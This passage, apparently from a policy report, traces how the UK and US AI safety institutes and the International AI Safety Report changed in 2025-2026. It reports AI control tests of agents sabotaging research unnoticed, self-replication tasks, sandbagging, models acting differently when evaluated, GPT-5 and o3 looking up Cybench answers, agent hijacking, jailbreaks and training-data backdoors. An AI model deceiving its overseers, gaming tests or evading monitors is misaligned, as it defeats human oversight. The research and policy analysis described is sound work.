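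Birtwistle thought the new remit was too narrow, and Khlaaf doubted that the institute could carry it out independently. Khlaaf's concern applied equally under the old name, because the institute had always needed the companies' permission to test unreleased models. The agreement with Anthropic made the concern more pressing, because the British government was now seeking Anthropic's help with public services while the institute tested the company's products.

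### What the institute worked on in 2025

Public figures on staff and money reveal little about the institute's priorities in 2025. Beaumont's review reports that the team grew but gives no number. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body, but that ranking doesn't show how many people work on each subject.

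By July the institute was recruiting for the new team. It advertised for someone to lead its work on criminal misuse and for an engineer to study how AI agents could assist criminals, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

After the name change, the institute's grants still covered more than security. Its first fund under the new name, which techUK (2025) dates to March, offered up to £200,000 per project. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund invited research on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 it had chosen its first grantees and its total funding had reached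 £27 million, the AI Security Institute announced. That sum shows that alignment was more than a token interest, but it includes money from partners, so it does not show how much of the institute's own budget went to alignment.

The fullest evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025. It describes six areas of risk.

- **Cyber misuse** covers AI that helps people carry out attacks on computer systems.
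- **Dual-use science** covers scientific skills that people could also misuse. The institute withheld the details of this work.
- **Criminal misuse** covers AI's help with other crimes.
- **Autonomous systems** covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, or whose misuse escalates out of control.
- **Societal resilience** covers the effects of widespread adoption on the economy and society.
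- **Human influence** covers manipulation, persuasion and deception by AI.

The clearest loss was bias, which was in the 2023 plan but is not among the six areas. It is harder to tell how much research stopped, because the 2024 joint tests had not covered bias either. The institute had at least been willing to fund outside work on it.

Two of the six areas were largely new. To test for criminal misuse, the institute and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors. Some requests were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. Researchers reworded them to make a larger set, which they sent to several models. Another model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test measured whether a model would comply, but not whether its advice would work. It also used only single written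 messages, while a real criminal could ask follow-up questions or request a fake voice.

The other new area, societal resilience, is harder to reconcile with the new name. The institute planned to track how people and businesses were using AI, and to study overreliance on it, unstable markets and threats to the economy from changes in employment. Employment was missing from the institute's first plan but entered its programme within three months of the renaming.

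Work on loss of control continued and became more ambitious. The institute's control team built imitations of AI companies' internal computer systems. Testers gave an AI agent a legitimate job in them, such as editing code, and checked whether it could also leak secrets or sabotage safety research without its monitors noticing. The alignment team worked on ways to guarantee that AI systems remain honest even when they become more capable than people. According to the agenda, nobody yet had a reliable way to stop sufficiently capable systems from getting around safeguards and causing harm.

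Research on human influence also continued. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective chatted with another player and tried to work out that player's gender. The second player was told either to tell the truth or to deceive. An AI chatbot could take either role, so the researchers could measure how well it lied and how well it detected lies. The institute described such skills as a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control.

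That connection may help explain why the institute kept research on manipulation but dropped research on bias. The institute said it chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI made worse, and that a government body was well placed to address. A chatbot that deceives its operators can meet all three conditions. Much discrimination involves simpler systems and does not need a government body to test for it, but the same is true of some economic effects the institute decided to track.

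The group of government institutes that Britain had helped to launch also dropped "safety" from its name that year, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US institute had already changed its name.

### What the Frontier AI Trends Report measured

On 18 December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of testing. The report covered models released between 2022 and October 2025 but did not identify individual models. For most tests, researchers ran each task ten times per model, then tracked the best performance so far. The public could use these results to judge Kyle's claim of a clear upward trend, although the results came from the same institute and outsiders could not inspect the most sensitive tasks.

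| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| "Apprentice" cyber tasks | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
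| Expert time needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months. In 2025 it tested the first model to solve an expert-level task, meaning one that typically requires more than ten years of experience. The institute cautioned that its figures might be too low. When researchers spent two weeks improving the software that connects one model to its tools, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

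Longer attacks remained difficult for models. The institute built a computer network to imitate a target and hid nine flags in it, each marking a stage of an attack. It reported results for the first three flags. Models increasingly reached the easiest of these but rarely reached the other two, even when researchers tested each stage separately. In 2026 the institute reported much stronger results on similar simulations.

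The institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on chemistry and biology. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than those experts. This confirms what Kyle said in Munich about PhD-level performance, but making a weapon takes much more than answering questions.

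Another study tested the danger more directly by having people without scientific training write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Some used frontier models, and the others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set of instructions, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. In internal studies, novices with access to a model could also succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to join them in the right order.

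The safeguards results were more encouraging than Kyle's speech had suggested, but only in some areas. For every system, testers posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours shows that a determined developer can make one much harder to find, but it concerned only two models and biology, one of the best-defended subjects. Testers could often get answers much more easily in other subjects. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were especially hard to protect because users can remove their safeguards.

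Self-replication means that a system makes copies of itself without being told to. The institute divided this into steps, such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account. It tested models on simplified versions of 11 tasks. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A real system would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of escape.

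To see whether models would attempt such things, researchers used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. Models could sandbag when asked, but the monitor found none that stated an intention to do it unprompted. In a few cases a model noticed that researchers were evaluating it and acted differently. The monitor relied on models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that hid its intentions.

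Together, these tests support Kyle's claim about rising capabilities, for loss of control as well as misuse, so they do not justify limiting "security" to threats from criminals and hostile states.

The Trends Report also had a chapter on societal impacts, an area Meyer had expected the institute to stop working on. Researchers measured persuasion by recording people's political attitudes before and after conversations with different models. Larger models changed attitudes more. Training a model specifically to persuade had an even greater effect, but it could also make the model's claims less accurate. Beaumont reported that a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants became the institute's first paper in *Science*.

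Evidence of political harm outside experiments was weaker. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who used AI to look up political issues became about as well informed as those who searched the internet themselves. However, someone could still design a persuasive model to mislead people.

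The institute also asked a representative sample of 2,028 people in Britain about emotional reliance on AI. A third had used it for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. Researchers also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual hourly rate, and many users described anxiety, disturbed sleep or other symptoms resembling withdrawal. People who post about an outage are unlikely to be typical users, so the posts show that strong dependence exists but not how common it is. The survey gives a better idea of how many people might be at risk of it.

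The harms studied in this research can occur without an attacker, and the institute continued the work after the renaming. In April 2026 it published work on reducing sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its societal work in the Trends Report was limited to effects closely tied to advances in AI, rather than more diffuse economic or environmental ones. The institute also examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data.

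The institute's estimates also gave some support to Kyle's instruction to test open models. Using outside data, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a smaller gap than two years earlier. If that estimate is right, a dangerous capability in a well-guarded commercial model could appear within a year in an open model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

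## The US institute becomes a centre for standards and innovation, 2025

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had renamed its own institute almost four months earlier, and ministers there had claimed that the new name would not change its work. Lutnick presented his reform as a break with the previous administration, and he gave the US institute some tasks, such as tracking international competition in AI, that had little to do with danger.

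### Trump's January orders

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only fault in AI systems he mentioned was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which Biden's order had included.

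The revocation did not close the institute, although the Commerce Department had set it up to support work under Biden's order. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. The institute's future therefore depended on whether officials decided that it stood in the way of American dominance. Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

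The Republican Party had already promised to repeal Biden's order in its 2024 election platform (The National, 2026), so new evidence about AI does not explain the revocation.

### Staff cuts and deleted words

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its programme for the American chip industry, and concluded that the cuts would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure the same day, but some of its sources said that nobody had made a final decision.

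The first round of dismissals was much smaller. On 4 March Axios (2025) reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them from the chip offices. None of the 73 were technical staff, so they did not include the people who ran the institute's tests. Over the previous month, however, the institute's director had left and the administration had excluded its staff from the Paris summit.

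Lutnick had given little sign of wanting to close the institute. At his confirmation hearing he said NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that they understood AI. Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would not fit well with that praise.

Better evidence supports reports that NIST changed the wording of its partners' objectives. The partners belonged to a consortium of more than 280 organisations that NIST had formed to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST sent them a revised research agreement in early March 2025 and told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic status.

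NIST's own documents match this account. When NIST first invited members in 2023, it listed responsible AI among the kinds of expertise it wanted. In the founding notice, reproduced in NIST's *Federal Register Notice*, it wrote that the consortium's measurements would promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and reused most of that sentence, but evidently removed "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", leaving "the development and use of AI".

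A university can still study discrimination with its own money after a word is removed from its joint agreement with NIST, but it can no longer expect NIST to treat that study as part of their shared work. The reorganised consortium has a group with "bias" in its title, but the group's task is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts by reducing faults such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information. FedScoop described the 2026 changes as continuing a trend away from safety. That is true of NIST's work on discrimination, but NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

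### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick set out six tasks for the institute in the US Department of Commerce's statement of 3 June. The table compares each task with what the institute had done or planned under Biden.

| Task in June 2025 | Earlier equivalent |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Draft guidance on misuse, July 2024 |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" to national security | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tests of Claude and o1, 2024 |
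| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Largely new |
| Assess adversaries' AI for security flaws and malign foreign influence, including backdoors | Largely new |
| Develop tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Government specialists helped to test o1, 2024 |
| Oppose burdensome regulation abroad and secure American dominance of AI standards | Diplomacy on who should write the rules for AI, 2024 |

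Three of these tasks continued existing work with a narrower purpose. The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, but Lutnick kept only national security. In a presentation a week later, NIST (2025) confirmed that the institute would remain inside the agency as industry's main point of contact with the government.

The search for backdoors addressed a new kind of threat. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave in response to a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code for most customers but insert a flaw when the customer is an American power company. The attacker in that case is the developer, whereas the 2024 tests had mostly looked for help that a model might give to criminals among its users.

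Lutnick wanted the institute to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, a task that does not concern a danger from AI. It may also conflict with the institute's testing, because finding a serious danger in an American model would give those governments a reason to regulate. The old institute had also served American diplomacy, but in 2024 the Commerce Department had presented safety as helping innovation.

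### What "demonstrable" excludes

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable risks" but gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. His list resembles the one in Biden's order but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control.

The word "demonstrable" does not exclude loss of control, although Lutnick may have wanted the institute to study only proven harms and ignore speculation. Nobody had shown by June 2025 that an AI model had enabled a biological attack, and in the 2024 tests Claude did much worse than human experts on most of the laboratory questions. If biosecurity counts as demonstrable, the word must mean that a test can measure the relevant skill, even if the harm has never occurred. Much of loss of control would then qualify too, because the UK institute was already measuring whether models could obtain computing power, copy themselves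 or sabotage research unnoticed.

Lutnick restricted the tests to national security, so discrimination and job losses fell outside the mandate, even though discrimination is one of the easiest harms to demonstrate.

The mandate came closest to covering loss of control in its task on foreign systems, where Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior". It treats hidden misbehaviour as something an adversary builds into a product. An American model could also learn by accident to deceive its operators during training, and some of the same tests might reveal it.

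NIST describes agent hijacking as one of its key areas of focus, and the institute began this work under its old name. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows the attacker instead of its user, and might send out the user's private data. Hijacking is misuse because it requires an attacker, but it also tests how reliably an agent sticks to its user's task.

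The institute also found agents breaking the rules with no attacker involved. Its researchers searched the records of 40 cyber challenges from Cybench, a public set of tests, for cases where a model had looked up the answer online. They found three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and submitted the hidden string it contained. None of the other models examined, including DeepSeek's R1 and several of Anthropic's, had solved a challenge this way. NIST treated such cases mainly as a measurement problem, because they make a model look more skilled than it is. A researcher worried about loss of control might ask whether the model knew the shortcut was forbidden, and whether it would take one in a more dangerous setting.

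### How Chinese models became a category of risk

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller wrote, in an analysis summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that R1 performed nearly as well as the best closed American models but had cost much less to develop. That raised doubts about American export controls, which were meant to slow China down by denying it advanced technology.

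DeepSeek also became popular with ordinary Americans. Its chatbot quickly reached the top of Apple's American app store, according to *DeepSeek*, Stoyanovich's (2025) testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, which held a hearing in April on what DeepSeek meant for national security. Early in the year, CSIS had warned in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that users could alter the model's safety mechanisms as well as its functions, and that such risks might affect how the new administration balanced innovation against security.

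In a letter of 1 August, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) asked Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese open models. They also asked whether the models were passing American data to the Chinese military, and how he planned to use CAISI to investigate.

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. It directed the institute to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan also called for testing whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese state's account of events, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

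This category differs from those in the International AI Safety Report, which sorts risks by how the harm comes about. The American one starts from the developer's nationality and so combines several unrelated worries:

- a criminal might use a Chinese model because its safeguards are weak;
- an outsider might hijack an agent built on it;
- the Chinese state might read what users type, or influence what they believe;
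- American companies might lose customers.

The remedies differ too. Running the model on one's own computer would keep the data off Chinese servers but would not stop a hijacking. Losing customers is a commercial problem that AI safety measures cannot fix.

DeepSeek's success probably explains much of this new attention to China. Trump's January order referred to global dominance without naming a rival, while the tasks Lutnick set in June repeatedly mentioned adversaries and foreign AI. Kyle told the UK institute to test models from any country without discussing the results publicly, which suggests that the British government also reacted to DeepSeek. Since both governments seem to have responded, R1's release looks like the cause of the new interest in foreign models, but it does not explain why the Americans chose to publish a comparison of American and Chinese products.

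### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The institute published its comparison on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute tested DeepSeek's original R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. The institute used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

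NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later assessment of another Chinese model, includes scores for most of the same models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the benchmarks. Stronger models from both countries have since replaced all the models in the table.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
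| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

The best American score was higher than V3.1's in every row, and the gap was widest in the cyber tests. That gap is in one respect reassuring for a government worried about AI-assisted attacks, because the Chinese model, which anyone could download, was less capable of carrying them out. But V3.1 did better than gpt-oss at science, mathematics and repairing software, and slightly better than Opus 4 at science. Whether DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", as Lutnick said in NIST's press release, depends on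 the subject and the American model it is compared with.

The institute also compared prices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model to achieve the same results, even though DeepSeek was known for being cheap. iHLS noted that the testers matched models by performance and ignored their size. This is a sensible way for a buyer to compare models, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

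The security findings were more serious. In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on frontier American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

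The institute also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In its later study of Kimi K2 Thinking, which used a larger set of questions, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

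NIST removed fairness from its partners' objectives in March, but six months later the institute was working on bias again, this time by measuring political slant in foreign models.

### Security findings and sales talk

Lutnick used the results to promote American products, saying in the press release that they showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The institute's researchers were more careful. MeriTalk reported that they called the results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" in their measurements and said that including a model did not imply it was better than any other. Supporters of a device ban on DeepSeek nevertheless soon used the report in Congress, according to Axios.

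The angriest criticism came from Hartford, a developer whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes and distributes models without safeguards, so he has an interest in defending open models, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He argued that the institute had failed to distinguish between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own machine, which does not. This is a fair point about data, and it matters because the institute counted a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads as part of the problem. He also wrote that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying. NIST's summary lists neither among its findings, although the senators had asked about both. But running the model locally does not remove the hijacking risk the institute reported, because an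 agent on a company's own computer can still read a malicious email and follow its instructions.

Hartford was partly wrong about the choice of models. He said the institute had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open. He was right that one open model is too few. Developers of open models often spend less on safeguards, and users can remove them, so DeepSeek's weakness may have more to do with openness or a small budget than with China. Adding Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, as he suggested, would have helped to separate these explanations.

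He also objected that the institute had tested for Chinese political bias without checking American models for American bias, and that outsiders could not verify its private benchmarks. There is a good reason to keep benchmark questions secret, since developers can train a model on questions they have seen. The one-sided test of political bias is harder to defend as science. It makes sense only if the aim is to detect foreign influence, which was one of the tasks Lutnick had set.

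Later evaluations suggest that the institute was willing to publish results that favoured Chinese developers. In 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, and NIST reported that publicly available attacks had never succeeded against it. NIST also estimated that year that Chinese models were generally about eight months behind the best American ones, but found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than models of similar ability. The measurements of 2025 therefore seem more trustworthy than the press release that accompanied them. The political purpose of the 2025 evaluation shows mainly in its choice of questions, since a study of danger does not need to compare prices or count downloads.

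### The international network changes its name

The US institute also belonged to an international group that was dropping the word "safety". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump's election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their stated mission was to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to minimise harm.

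Members met again in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute announced it on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The next day, UK ministers issued a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, saying that the name reflected "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology, and that Britain would coordinate the network. They wrote about trust, adoption, jobs and business opportunities, but did not mention risk or harm.

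The ten members stayed the same, and the new name fits much of their earlier work, which was mainly exchanging methods for testing AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul, where they continued this exchange and worked on a guide to good practice. Ministers did not say which members had wanted the change. Naming the network after measurement probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, and the UK and the US had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names.

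A test result is of little use until someone decides which results would be alarming. In the 2024 mission statement, the members' reason for measuring AI was to reduce harm. By 2025, governments could all support the science of measurement without agreeing on why they wanted tests, whether to keep AI from being used for weapons, to reassure customers or to compare products with China's.

### Continuity or a change of priorities

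Within weeks of the American renaming, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie quotes him in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as saying that this continuation reflected bipartisan support for keeping America's lead in AI while monitoring the technology's risks. Carson took the institute's focus on security flaws, model evaluation and risks from both American and foreign models as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security must go together. MacKenzie added that NIST had begun evaluating frontier AI in Trump's first term and that the president's budget proposal maintained funding for AI research.

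Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a deeper change. In his view, the government had moved from a vision of AI governance centred on long-term risk and public accountability to a competing one centred on innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Carson's account of the testing is convincing. The institute concentrated on cyber skills and biology in 2024, and Lutnick told it to continue that work. It also kept working with Britain, and NIST's news list includes joint work by the two institutes under their new names. Carvao may also have overestimated how much the old institute did about long-term risk, since its published tests of Claude and o1 did not examine whether a model would deceive people or resist correction.

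Carvao was right, though, that the institute's purpose had changed. Under the 2024 vision, staff could have argued that studying discrimination or loss of control was part of their job, but after June 2025 they would have had to present either subject as a national security issue. The institute had also taken on work unrelated to safety. In 2024 it compared Claude and o1 with other models to find out how dangerous they might be. Its 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American rivals also covered price and popularity.

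## The Key Updates and the second full report, October 2025 to February 2026

The International AI Safety Report kept "safety" in its title while both institutes were dropping the word, but its chapters went from covering 13 risks in the first full edition, published in January 2025, to eight in the second, published on 3 February 2026. Two short reports called Key Updates came out between the two editions, one mainly about new capabilities and dangers and the other about safeguards.

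### Why one report a year was too slow

The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, but it was out of date before it was published. OpenAI soon released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note that AI had become more capable since his colleagues assessed the risks.

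o3 was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models by rewarding correct solutions, and can improve the answers further by letting the model use more computing power on each question. Earlier progress had depended largely on building bigger models. In an opinion article, Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the Report's writers recalled that reasoning models had been new and their implications uncertain when the first edition came out. By October 2025 millions of people were using them every day.

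The writers started the Key Updates so that policymakers would not have to wait a year for such news. The first came out on 15 October, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and the second on 25 November, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Each covers only selected subjects on which much had changed, so the lack of a section on privacy or copyright in the first does not mean the writers had stopped caring about either.

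### The first Key Update: biology, cyber, oversight and work

The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported fast progress on tests and slower progress on realistic work. The best models of August 2025 correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level problems, while models from early 2024 had answered under 5%. In a year, the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a person would need. But the best agent finished only 30% of 175 office tasks at an imaginary software company.

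The writers concluded that AI systems might soon help people develop biological weapons. In one study, models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. Scientists usually learn such skills through laboratory practice, so inexperience has been an obstacle for would-be attackers. Automated laboratories that accept remote instructions could also cut some experiments from months to hours. However, many of the studies had no peer review or independent replication, and experts still disagreed about whether the models would substantially help a realistic attacker.

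The evidence on cyberattacks came from real use as well as tests. AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models to analyse known flaws and write hacking tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software and repaired 61%. Defenders can use the same skill, and the International AI Safety Report left open which side would gain more. It treated people working with AI as the main near-term threat, because models still struggled to carry out a whole attack without guidance.

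The update also covered whether people could still monitor and control AI models. A few studies had found models that could recognise a test and behave differently in it, for example by performing below their ability. The update warned that this might increase the risk of losing control of AI systems after release, but noted that nearly all the evidence came from laboratories. Testers can look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, although that text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

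The findings on work were less alarming. In a large survey, 51% of professional software developers said they used AI tools every day. Developers with AI assistance completed 26% more tasks in trials at big companies, but 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with it. Several studies found no effect on overall employment or wages, but one found a possible decline in jobs for young workers in occupations that use AI heavily.

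AI companions, chatbots designed for lasting personal relationships, also had their own section. Some of these services reported tens of millions of active users. The section described possible benefits for lonely or depressed people, but also cited reports of emotional dependence and self-harm.

### Biological safeguards without proof of danger

Some of the update's most important evidence on biology was that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against its use for weapons, although none had shown that its model was dangerous enough to need them.

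All three companies have written frameworks that set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and could not establish that it had reached the level that requires stronger protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but could not rule out that further tests would show it had. It therefore released the model with tighter security against theft and restrictions aimed at weapons development.

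OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, treating both as "High capability" models. It called this a precaution because it lacked "definitive evidence" that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and the company added protections.

These decisions reversed the usual burden of proof, because the companies acted when they could not show that a model was safe enough. Better proof is hard to get. The most direct method is an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without an AI model, as the UK institute's test of novices did. Researchers cannot have volunteers make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Most early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were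 small and soon out of date.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, cited a newer study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with such tasks. The study came from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 4, and its result still needed confirmation from larger studies.

Three competitors made similar decisions even though safeguards cost money and can annoy legitimate researchers, which is some evidence of real danger. But "we could not rule it out" also reflects the limits of the tests, so a better study could reduce the concern without any change in the models.

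The companies' safeguards also do not protect specialised biological models, many of which anyone can download. In one survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers in another study used a biological model to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

### The second Key Update: how well safeguards work

In November, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) turned from the dangers to the methods for preventing them. Its main finding was that no single safeguard was reliable, so developers were using several at once, which engineers call defence-in-depth. Against the criminal who wants to attack a hospital, the developer could first train the model to refuse. If that failed, a filter could block the harmful answer, and monitoring could later identify the account. The hospital's own ability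 to keep working during an attack would be the last layer.

Attackers can still get through these layers. In one public exercise, participants found more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. Developers reported that such attacks were succeeding less often over time, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Even a defence that stops about 93% of single attempts would fail that often against ten, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

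Attackers can also interfere with training. One study found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular phrases, regardless of the model's size. The US institute had orders to look for this kind of backdoor in foreign models, but the finding means that someone other than the developer could plant one. In another study, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

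The writers estimated that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Modified open image generators had already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material.

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but these describe what companies intend to do, and most remain voluntary. Removing harmful material from training data seemed to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

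### Why the 2026 edition covered fewer risks

Bengio and colleagues limited the second full edition to "emerging risks", which they defined as those that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". Besides Bengio's two reasons, high uncertainty and the work of the UN panel, they cited the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories had distinguished the dangers particular to frontier models from broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. The second edition mostly covered frontier risks, whereas the first had covered both kinds.

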